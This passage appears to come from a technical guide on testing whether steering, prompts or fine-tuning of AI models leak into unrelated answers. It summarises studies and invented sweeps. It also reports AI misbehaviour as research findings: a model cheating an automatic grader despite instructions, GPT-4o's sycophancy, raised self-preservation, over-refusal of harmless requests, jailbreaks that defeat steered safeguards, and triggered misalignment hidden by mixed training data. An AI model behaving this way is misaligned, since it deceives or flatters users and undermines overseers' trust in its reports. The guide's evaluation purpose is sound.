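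One possible explanation for such side effects is that different behaviours share internal directions, so steering one also changes the others. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) attributes effects across categories to such shared subspaces. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered models against social stereotypes. The steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. Aggregate scores hid this difference. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes the overlap between behaviours worse, though this is still a hypothesis. The result is another reason to test on the exact model that users will get.

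### Side effects close to the target

Broad tests can also miss side effects that appear only in conversations resembling the target. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide specificity into three kinds:

- General specificity: the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity: behaviour closely related to the target stays the same.
- Robust specificity: that related behaviour also survives unusual or adversarial inputs.

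Goyal and Daumé first tried to reduce needless refusals, such as refusing to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, while preserving refusals of harmful requests. They tested five methods on each of four models. The steered models mostly kept their general abilities and their refusals of plainly worded harmful requests. But when the harmful requests were preceded by a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safeguards), safety scores were 5 to 30 points lower after steering than before it in all 20 combinations of model and method. Llama 8B scored 55% before steering and 19 to 30 points less afterward. Goyal and Daumé describe this as a drop of 35% to 55%, relative to the starting score.

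They found a plausible cause in the activations. Jailbreaks make harmful requests look more like harmless ones inside the model, and the vector pushes the model to comply with anything that looks harmless.

Their second task is closer to leakage. They steered models to trust a supplied passage over their own knowledge when the two conflict. The steered models answered about as well as before when given no passage, but much worse when given one that was on a related subject and irrelevant to the question. For example, one passage named the winner of the 1996 college basketball championship when the question was about 1994. Qwen 7B's accuracy with such passages fell from 25% to between 1% and 8%, depending on the method.

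Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tested near misses directly. They took harmful requests that a model had answered and steered the model to refuse them. For each request they generated ten harmless neighbours, five with the same sentence structure and five with the same alarming words. In Llama 8B, a conditional steering method called CAST reduced the share of harmless neighbours that the model answered from 97.1% to 70.8%, while the model's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell by only 0.07 points. Steering without a condition did more harm in Gemma 3 4B, where the share answered fell from 98.8% to 28.4%.

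The cause of the refusals varied as well. With one method, Llama 8B mostly refused harmless questions that shared the structure of a harmful one, but largely answered those that shared its words. The test set for a heat-pump vector should therefore include both questions that share a word with the steered subject and questions built like a typical heating question, such as "My fridge is 20 years old. What should I replace it with?"

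These studies score refusals, biases, opinions and correct answers, as most steering benchmarks do, but none counts how often the steered subject comes up in unrelated answers. The closest thing to a mention count is in AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that steers models towards concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. But as Goyal and Daumé point out, its stated aim is for the model to include the concept "even if the output is not related to the question". AxBench therefore treats as success behaviour that would be leakage in a product. A developer who wants to know whether soup recipes mention heat pumps has to add the mention rate to the test.

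### Choosing a strength

The basic procedure is to run the same on-topic and off-topic conversations at several steering strengths and plot the intended effect against the leakage. The strengths have to be chosen for each vector because the numbers aren't comparable across methods. Anthropic's sweet spot ended at 5, while Goyal and Daumé mostly searched between 0.5 and 4. Two methods can be compared fairly only at strengths that produce the same intended effect.

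Every strength also needs a control, a random vector of the same size. It plays the same role as a placebo instruction, by showing what happens when anything at all disturbs the activations. The disturbance can be considerable. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports how far steering moved a small model's next-word probabilities, on a scale where 0 means no change:

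| Strength | Steering vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| 25 | 0.117 | 0.065 |
| 30 | 0.170 | 0.095 |
| 40 | 0.303 | 0.181 |

At each strength, the random vector had more than half the effect of the real one. So a large change in a model's outputs isn't enough to show that the steered concept caused it.

These are invented results for the household assistant at four steering strengths, with the unsteered model in the bottom row. "Poor" answers are those a judge model marks as incoherent or off the point.

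| Strength | Heating answers that mention the grant | Off-topic answers that mention heat pumps or the grant | Same, random vector | Poor off-topic answers | Same, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 61% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 3% | 3% |
| 6 | 84% | 6.9% | 0.5% | 7% | 5% |
| 8 | 71% | 38.0% | 0.3% | 31% | 14% |
| None | 12% | 0.4% | | 2% | |

The random vectors leave the mention rate almost unchanged, so the leakage comes from the heat-pump direction. At strength 8, though, adding any vector of that size would have caused about 12 points of the 29-point increase in poor answers.

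Strength 8 can be ruled out because strength 6 has a larger intended effect and less leakage. The choice among the others depends on how much leakage comes with each gain in intended effect. Going from 2 to 4 adds 36 points of intended effect and 0.8 points of leakage. Going from 4 to 6 adds 23 points of intended effect and 5.6 points of leakage, which is about eleven times as much leakage per point of intended effect.

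If the developers have set a limit of 1 point, strength 4 doesn't pass yet. Its measured leakage is 0.9 points, but with 1,000 answers in each condition, the 95% upper bound is about 1.6 points. They could collect more answers or try a strength of 3. They should then retest the strength they choose on fresh conversations, as they would the best of several paraphrases.

They should also compare steering with the plain directive. In the earlier invented figures, the directive got the grant into 95% of heating answers with 2.7 points of leakage, better than strength 6 on both measures. With results like these, there would be little reason to steer. Real results could favor either method, but the low relevance scores for steered answers in *What Can We Actually Steer?* suggest that the directive is worth trying first.

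Averages hide large differences between conversations. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun et al. (2025) made vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often reversed. At strength 4, the off-topic mentions might likewise come almost entirely from questions about damp walls, so the tester should plot the near, middle and far groups separately.

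A low mention rate doesn't rule out other damage, because steering can make answers worse even when the steered behaviour doesn't appear in them. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues strengthened a refusal feature to protect a model against jailbreaks. The more they strengthened it, the worse the model did on tests of factual recall and reasoning, even though it never refused a question on those tests.

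*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) proposes an automatic search for side effects that nobody thought to list. The search compares answers to matched prompts with and without the intervention, and limits the share of reported differences that are false alarms. It is a useful addition to a sweep, though running it at one or two candidate strengths should be enough.

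### Steering only some conversations

Developers can also give steering a condition. Lee and colleagues' method, CAST, uses two vectors. The behaviour vector, v, is an ordinary steering vector. The condition vector, c, comes from contrasting prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and works as a switch:

h′ = h + f × α × v

Here f is 1 if the activations are similar enough to the condition vector and 0 otherwise. A search over the training examples sets the threshold, the layer to check, and whether steering turns on above or below the threshold. Once the condition is met, steering stays on for the tokens that follow.

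Lee and colleagues used CAST to make models refuse harmful requests. The refusal rates before and after were:

| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Adding the same kind of vector without a condition also increased refusals of harmless requests. The condition clearly helped, although the harmless test requests came from the same dataset as the harmless training examples, which makes the task easier than it would be in a product. Conditions worked better for distinctive subjects. In an experiment where models had to refuse everything outside one category, hate speech was easier to separate from the rest than legal opinions. Home heating may be one of the harder subjects because it overlaps with plumbing, energy bills and damp.

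When a condition is triggered in the wrong conversation, the model is steered at full strength. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which introduces a rival method, reports that CAST scored 0% on two sets of maths problems in every model tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to answer them. One likely reason is that the harmless examples used to set the threshold contained too little maths. CAST barely changed Llama's MMLU score in PatchBench, so the failure isn't inevitable. Llama 8B also answered only slightly more of PatchBench's harmless neighbours under AlphaSteer (73.8%) than under CAST (70.8%).

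Siu and colleagues had mixed results with conditions of this kind. For harmful requests, a condition kept the full effect of unfiltered steering and reduced its entanglement. For bias, it performed poorly, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions that were not supposed to trigger steering. A condition also does not reduce side effects in the conversations where steering is meant to apply. For example, conditional steering against one type of hallucination left Llama partly jailbroken and far more biased.

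For leakage, a condition splits the problem into two parts that the tester can measure separately:

leakage = share of off-topic conversations where the condition fires × leakage in those conversations

In the invented sweep, strength 6 leaked by 6.5 points. If a condition fires in 2% of off-topic conversations and those leak by the same amount, the total is 0.13 points. But the misfires will mostly be near misses, like the letter about a cold radiator, and if those leak by 40 points, the total is 0.8. Measuring how often the condition fires takes little compute, even on a very large sample, because the model only has to read each prompt, not write an answer. If the condition can also switch on partway through an answer, the test needs some full answers as well.

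Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the on-off switch with a gradual one. Their method, DSAS, trains a simple classifier at each layer to tell examples that need steering from examples that don't. For every token, the classifier gives a number g between 0 and 1, and the model uses a mixture:

new activations = (1 − g) × original + g × steered

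If steering only adds αv to h, this becomes h + gαv, so g scales the strength for each token. At a strength of 6, a token about radiators with g = 0.9 would be steered at 5.4, and a token about lentils with g = 0.03 at about 0.2.

In their most vivid example, the researchers steered a model away from bananas. One test prompt, unrelated to fruit, began a story about an old man in a forest with two sons. Under ordinary steering, the model continued it with computer code for two of the three methods and with an ancient Chinese text for the third. With DSAS, it continued the old man's story for all three, even at twice the strength. Those are single examples, but the researchers also measured toxic language, with the same limit on how much fluency and knowledge each method could lose. In Qwen 2.5 7B, toxicity was 29.4% without steering, 14.2% with a standard steering method and 9.8% when they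 added DSAS to it, with almost the same MMLU score. CAST got 11.1%, better than DSAS combined with either of the other two steering methods, so the gradual switch isn't always the best choice.

DSAS needed only 32 examples of each kind in these experiments, but 32 control sentences can't represent everything people ask a household assistant. If the classifier can't distinguish the two kinds, g stays near 0.5 for every token. The household assistant would then steer every soup recipe at half strength, which in the invented sweep means a strength of 3 and leakage between 0.1 and 0.9 points.

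## Testing changes made by training

A trained-in habit is harder to isolate than a directive or a steering vector because the developer can't switch it off for the comparison. Training changes the model's weights, so the baseline is a copy of the model saved just before training began. If the developer taught ten habits in the same round, the difference between the two copies includes the effects of all ten.

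Developers usually teach a model habits in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply example answers for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rewards some more than others, and training makes the rewarded kinds more common. Either kind of training can take place under a particular system prompt, but the resulting habit can also appear without that prompt. OpenAI's goblins are a well-documented example.

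### OpenAI's goblins

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), staff began checking it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem especially alarming at the time. Such a habit is hard to notice because a single "little goblin" in a metaphor is harmless. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression with little connection to what the conversation needs, so identifying one requires comparing many similar answers.

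Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in one setting. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, each with its own system prompt, and the "Nerdy" personality produced 66.7% of all goblin mentions but only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. Its prompt began "You are an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human" and told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The published parts of the prompt don't mention creatures.

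OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same tasks. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score answers containing either word higher. This percentage doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

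The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt. To find out whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked mention rates during training, with and without that prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

Reusing the model's answers as training data probably made this worse. Once some rewarded answers mentioned goblins, the model mentioned them more often. Some of its answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made it even more likely to mention goblins. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The data also mentioned frogs, but most of those mentions were legitimate.

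OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and the habit persisted without the prompt that had set it off. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy.

For Codex, OpenAI therefore added a line telling GPT-5.5 never to talk about these animals "or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant to the user's question. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* pointed out that the line appears twice in the published instructions. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* called this a band-aid, which seems fair because the line doesn't change the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that deletes the line for users who want the model to talk about goblins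 again.

### How many goblins that was

The concentration in Nerdy is more extreme than it first appears. Nerdy had 66.7% of the mentions in 2.5% of the responses, and everything else had 33.3% in 97.5%:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

If OpenAI counted each response at most once, a Nerdy response was about 78 times as likely to mention a goblin as a non-Nerdy one.

OpenAI's figures don't include the actual rate, though. A rise of 175% means 2.75 times as many mentions, which could be an increase from 4 in a million answers to 11 in a million, or from 4% to 11%. The ratio of 78 means that the rate outside Nerdy was at most about 1.3%, which is what it would have been if every Nerdy response had mentioned a goblin. Some users complained of goblins in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, but that can't have been the usual experience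 outside Nerdy.

The missing base rates also make "nearly the same relative proportion" hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mentions under the Nerdy prompt rose from 1% to 10%, and mentions without it from 0.02% to 0.2%. Both rates rose tenfold, but one rose by 9 percentage points and the other by 0.18. With 97.5% of responses outside Nerdy, the smaller rise would still account for about 44% of all the additional mentions. A report on a trained model should therefore give the absolute rates and each prompt's share of traffic.

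The spread also looks different in the released product. PC Gamer gives figures for the change in goblin mentions from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4:

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell |

These rises are far from proportional. OpenAI's claim was about samples taken during training and didn't explain why the finished product looked so different. Later training may have suppressed the habit in some personalities, or their prompts may have left less room for metaphors. Either way, a tester can't infer leakage in one personality from leakage in another.

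### Whether a habit stays with its prompt

OpenAI reported no comparison with a model trained without the Nerdy reward, so its evidence about the cause is circumstantial, though fairly convincing. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a more controlled experiment on two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They had a model answer about 10,000 ordinary requests under an instruction to include a goblin every time. An answer about the time in Perth, for example, appealed to the ancient wisdom of the goblins. They then fine-tuned models on these answers under various system prompts that did not mention goblins, and counted goblins in the answers to new questions.

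| Training | Goblins under the training prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| "You are a helpful assistant", Llama 3.1 8B | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Three other prompts, averaged | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| The same three, after earlier goblin training with no system prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

A habit learned under a bland prompt spread widely, while one learned under the other prompts mostly stayed confined to its training prompt, unless the model had already learned it with no system prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models have a default persona that influences answers under every prompt, and that training under a prompt close to the default changes this persona, while training under a more distinctive prompt makes a more local change. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from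 their default state. Across 15 prompts and four habits, greater distance correlated with less spread (an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama). They warn that distance predicts which prompts will confine a habit better than others, but not how far a given habit will spread.

One of their prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. A model trained to mention goblins under that prompt did so 61.9 percentage points more often with it than with other prompts, so the habit hardly spread. OpenAI's own goblin habit therefore plausibly spread mainly through its feedback loop, which put answers written under the Nerdy prompt into later rounds of training. However, OpenAI's habit began with reinforcement learning, and habits learned that way may spread more easily. When Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems, the model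 learned to cheat the automatic grader in 49.8% of its answers. It cheated about as often (53.6%) under a prompt that told it not to.

One tested remedy penalises the model during training for changing its answers when there is no system prompt. The share of answers containing goblins under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5% in Qwen and from 50.5% to 6.1% in Llama, and the habit was no weaker under its own prompt. That still leaves goblins in about one answer in twenty, which a company would not want, so a model trained this way needs the same leakage test as any other.

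### Can a prompt predict what training will do?

Fine-tuning takes more work than editing a prompt, so it would be useful if developers could use a prompt to predict the side effects of training. Before training the invented household assistant to promote heat pumps, for example, they could prompt it to be keen on heat pumps, measure what else changed, and expect similar changes from training.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested this kind of shortcut on 24 traits, including flattery, power-seeking, cooperation, risk-taking and care for animals. They induced each trait in four ways:

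- a system prompt asking for the trait
- eight example answers placed before the question
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers
- reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait

The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (the model before its training as an assistant) and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Not every method suited every model, so 240 runs remained. After each run, a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100 on all 24 traits, with at least 100 test questions per trait. The researchers discarded 24 runs that had barely changed the trait they targeted.

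Spillover is the change in one trait, B, when the researchers induce another trait, A:

spillover(A → B) = score for B after inducing A − score for B before

The scores in this formula are log odds rather than the judge's raw numbers:

score for B = average over the test questions of ln(q / (1 − q)) / σ, where q = (judge's score + 0.5) / 101

As with mention rates, log odds give more weight to changes near the ends of the scale. Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of that trait's log odds, puts all the traits on a common scale.

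Inducing one trait always moved others. For each run, Hunter and colleagues averaged how far the other traits moved, in either direction, and divided by the shift in the target trait. The median ratio was 0.27, so if training raised its target by 2 units, the other traits typically moved by an average of about half a unit. The ratio stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method and model, and larger shifts in the target came with larger shifts in the other traits.

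The researchers compared several predictions with the actual spillover from supervised fine-tuning to see which shifts could have been foreseen. They scored each prediction by its rank correlation with the actual shifts, which is 1 if the prediction puts them all in the right order.

| Prediction based on | Correlation with fine-tuning spillover |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning other models on the same data | 0.71 |
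| A system prompt for the trait, same model | 0.58 |
| Average shift when fine-tuning targeted other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning, same model | 0.42 |
| Best forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | About 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecast of its own changes | 0.24 |

So a prompt test partly predicts the effects of training, and it did better than a strong model that could read all the test questions and scoring rules before making its forecast. But 0.58 is well short of perfect prediction, and some of the unexpected changes were undesirable. In all three models, fine-tuning for cooperation made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests, by 0.84 units on average. Training a model to claim that it is sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10 units.

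A prompt test is most useful for choosing what to measure. If telling the assistant to be keen on heat pumps also makes it pushier, pushiness should be one of the expected leaks to measure after training. The trained model should still be tested even if the prompt test finds no leaks. A smaller model fine-tuned on the same data might be a better preliminary test, since other models gave the best predictions here, although some of them were of similar or larger size.

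### Training on nothing in particular

One of the two predictions at 0.58 in the table ignores the target trait completely. It assumes, for example, that fine-tuning for cooperation will shift sycophancy by the average amount that fine-tuning for all the other traits did. Hunter and colleagues call this common movement "drift", and it predicted spillover as accurately as the system prompts did. Much of what looks like spillover from a particular trait may therefore come from fine-tuning itself, whatever the target.

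The researchers also tested the training equivalent of a placebo instruction. They built datasets in the same way as the others but designed them to teach "nothing in particular", then trained three copies of each model on them. In Qwen3.5-9B, these neutral datasets shifted traits about half as much as typical spillover. The model claimed sentience a little more, refused slightly fewer harmful requests and showed less care for the user. Targeted fine-tuning pushed these traits in the same directions, but further. Across the 24 traits, Qwen's drift correlated strongly (0.88) with the difference between the assistant and its base version, which suggests that further training was undoing some of what had made it an assistant.

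A developer can separate drift from the effect of a subject by training a second copy on examples about something harmless, such as library opening hours. The second dataset should match the first in size, length and style, and the same model should write both sets of answers. In an earlier experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, Hunter and colleagues trained on ordinary answers written by three different models. With two of the three, Llama's traits clearly moved towards those of the model that wrote the examples.

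The researchers trained each combination of trait, method and model only once, so some of the differences between runs could be due to chance. Nearly all the scores come from one judge, though a second judge's scores on 1,200 answers correlated with them at 0.92. Some traits overlap by definition, and the example answers for one trait inevitably displayed others. The most important limit for measuring leakage is that the work studied traits rather than subjects. Almost any answer can be more or less agreeable, but most answers have no reason to mention heat pumps, so the ratio of 0.27 can't be converted into a mention rate.

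### Training less, and training fewer layers

Stopping early is the obvious way to limit a leak. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied what it costs. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice on one topic, such as medicine, and measured how often unsafe advice appeared on another, such as home repairs. They did the same for sycophancy. For each pair of topics, the two rates followed a nearly straight line after a standard transformation:

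Φ⁻¹(rate on the other topic) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes about 1.64. The intercept α and the slope β come from fitting the line to several trained models. With invented values of −2.5 and 0.6, the household assistant would behave like this:

| Heating answers that mention the grant | Predicted off-topic mentions |
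|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 2.3% |
| 95% | 6.5% |

Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual settings for preventing overfitting mostly moved the models along the same line, so these changes reduced the spread mainly by teaching the habit less well. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. It accounted for a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy, but only 67% for unsafe advice. A line from one model is therefore a rough guide to another. Nobody has shown that mentions of a subject follow such a line, least of all at the low rates that matter for a product.

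Updating only the last few layers of the model gave a lower slope for unsafe advice than updating only the first few, for all ten pairs of topics. One model trained this way on bad medical advice gave less bad advice on home repairs than a model with only its first layers updated, even when both gave bad medical advice at the same rate. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference, and the habit appeared on other topics about as often as on the training topic. A developer could try updating only the last few layers for the heat-pump habit, but would have to test whether it helps.

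### Patterns that nobody meant to teach

Investigators in the goblin case had a word to search for, but models can also learn accidental patterns in training data that developers haven't noticed. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports several in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all of its training data. About 250 examples taught it to reject false claims about inventions, such as the idea that James Watt invented the airplane. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 wrongly replied that he hadn't. Another 220 examples, out of 940,000, taught it that the research institute Ai2 had made it, and it sometimes said that Ai2 had made other companies' models too.

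The researchers trained new models with different amounts of this data to confirm the cause of the invention error. Removing the false-invention examples reduced the error, and so did adding examples that accepted true claims. For other errors, they used a tracing tool that takes a bad answer, finds the 1,000 training answers most like it in the relevant respect, and looks for features their questions share. For example, Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code when a question merely used formal words. In 831 of the 1,000 matching training examples, the question had formal, elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate", for instance, came mostly from a single set of programming exercises.

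Murray and colleagues also built a search tool that needs no access to training data, and it found similar errors in commercial models. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." Like PersistBench, the tool keeps the prompts that cause failures, so its results don't measure how often these errors occur.

If most of the training questions for the heat-pump habit happen to begin "How much does it cost to", the assistant might learn to mention grants in response to questions about prices rather than questions about heating. The off-topic conversations should therefore include questions that share accidental features with the training examples, such as "How much does it cost to learn the guitar?"

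The best-known broad effect of narrow training is emergent misalignment. After researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code, the models also praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Mixing harmless examples into the training data seemed to prevent this, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that it could simply hide the problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture in which 20% of the examples were insecure code. Fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard test questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt told it to answer the same questions in the form of a Python string, which resembles the coding examples.

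The trigger can also be something more ordinary, such as a mention of fishing. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Both models would have passed a test that used only generic questions.

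### Traces inside the model

A developer with access to the weights can also look for a trained subject before it appears in any answer. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for 33 models that other projects or their own had trained on something narrow, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. Their method has three steps:

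1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 pieces of random web text.
2. Subtract one model's activations from the other's at the first five tokens, in a middle layer, and average the differences.
3. Translate the average difference into the words it is closest to, or add it to the fine-tuned model as a steering vector and see what the model writes.

The web text was unrelated to the subject of the training, yet that subject usually showed up. For the model trained on financial advice, the closest words included "stocks", "investing" and "high". When the researchers steered this model with the difference and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about doubling your returns.

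Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained for. The agent identified the general aim in 91% of cases when it could ask the models five questions. The best agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, with 50 questions. The comparison shows how much a leakage test could miss if it relied only on ordinary conversation.

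A model can carry a readable trace without leaking, though. The subject became obvious only after the researchers translated or amplified a difference that might have had little effect on normal answers. The traces also seem specific to narrow training. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left few or none. Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed them, though the model sometimes learned the intended facts less well. A visible trace is a good reason to run a larger test, but the absence of one is weak evidence that a model is safe to release, because mixing can also produce a model that misbehaves only when a trigger is present.

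### The procedure for a trained habit

Suppose the developers of the household assistant drop the directive and fine-tune the model on 2,000 examples that mention the heat-pump grant in answers about heating. They do this under the system prompt "You are a home energy adviser," and the finished model will also serve as a general assistant under another prompt. They save a copy of the model at several points during training, called checkpoints, and give each one the same conversations. They also train a placebo copy on 2,000 examples about library opening hours. These results are invented:

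| Examples seen | Heating answers that mention the grant, adviser prompt | Off-topic mentions, adviser prompt | Off-topic mentions, general prompt | Placebo copy, off-topic mentions, general prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 500 | 62% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 4.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 7.7% | 2.9% | 0.5% |

Testing under both prompts reveals the spread earlier than testing under the general prompt alone. After 500 examples, the rate of off-topic mentions under the general prompt has changed too little to distinguish from the baseline in a test of 1,000 answers, but under the adviser prompt it has already tripled. A developer who tested only the general prompt would probably continue training without realising that anything was spreading.

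Comparing checkpoints, like comparing steering strengths, shows how much leakage comes with each gain in the intended effect. The first 1,000 examples raise the intended effect by 73 points and, under the general prompt, add 0.4 points of leakage beyond the placebo. The next 1,000 raise the intended effect by only 6 points and add another 2.0 points of leakage. The checkpoint at 1,000 examples is the better candidate, and the developers should retest it on new conversations.

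As with the wording of a directive, testing one copy is enough if the company will release that exact copy. To find out whether the training data is safe to use again, developers need to repeat the training two or three times with different random settings. Dubiński and colleagues, for example, trained three to six copies for each mixture of code and harmless examples.

The developers should also count mentions of heat pumps or the grant in any model answers they plan to reuse as training data. If they took 100,000 off-topic answers from the final checkpoint under the general prompt, about 2,900 would contain such a mention, and the next model would be trained on them without the adviser prompt.

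## Deciding on release and watching afterwards

A change can pass weeks of testing and still do damage after release because the tests didn't cover what it affected. Anthropic released such a change in April 2026, an instruction in the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool.

### The length instruction in Claude Code

According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company's new model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote much more than its predecessor, which helped on hard problems but used more tokens. One of the company's remedies was an instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words or fewer, unless the task needed more detail. The instruction covered only the length of messages, not the code.

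Staff tested the instruction for several weeks and found no decline on any of the evaluations they ran, so they released it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Anthropic was already investigating complaints that Claude had got worse, and as part of that work staff removed lines from the system prompt and used a broader set of evaluations to see what each line did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April and published its account three days later.

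A team that doesn't run the one evaluation that would show a problem will miss it, however long it tests. Small evaluations can also miss a drop of this size. Anthropic didn't give the name or size of the evaluation that showed the drop. When a team tests many lines on many evaluations, some scores will fall by chance, but a similar drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation.

Anthropic also said that the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. A test that added it to the old prompt could therefore have missed the problem. Two earlier changes made the complaints harder to interpret. In March the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, and a bug had begun deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions idle for over an hour. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline.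 Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it from staff in most sessions.

Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It will restrict instructions meant for one model to that model. It will also add a waiting period and a gradual rollout for changes that could make Claude less capable, and more of its staff will use the exact public version.

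### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback

OpenAI had made a similar mistake a year earlier, with training instead of a prompt. An update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to reward answers that users liked. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

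The update's results on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday the problem was clear, and staff changed the system prompt that night as a quick partial fix. On Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment and the user trials looked good.

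User approval is also likely to be a poor measure of leakage, because few people would give a good soup recipe a thumbs-down for one stray sentence about heat pumps.

### Writing the release rule first

A release rule states, before anyone has seen results, how much leakage is acceptable. Without one, a team that has spent weeks on a directive can always find a reason why 0.4 points isn't much. The rule needs a limit for each form of leakage, and the upper bound of the measured leakage has to fall below it. These limits are invented:

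| Form of leakage | Heat-pump grant | Political or harmful subject |
|---|---|---|
| Open mentions, weighted by traffic | 0.3 points | 0.01 points |
| Open mentions, near group | 2 points | 0.1 points |
| Association, for each listed term | 1 point | 0.3 points |
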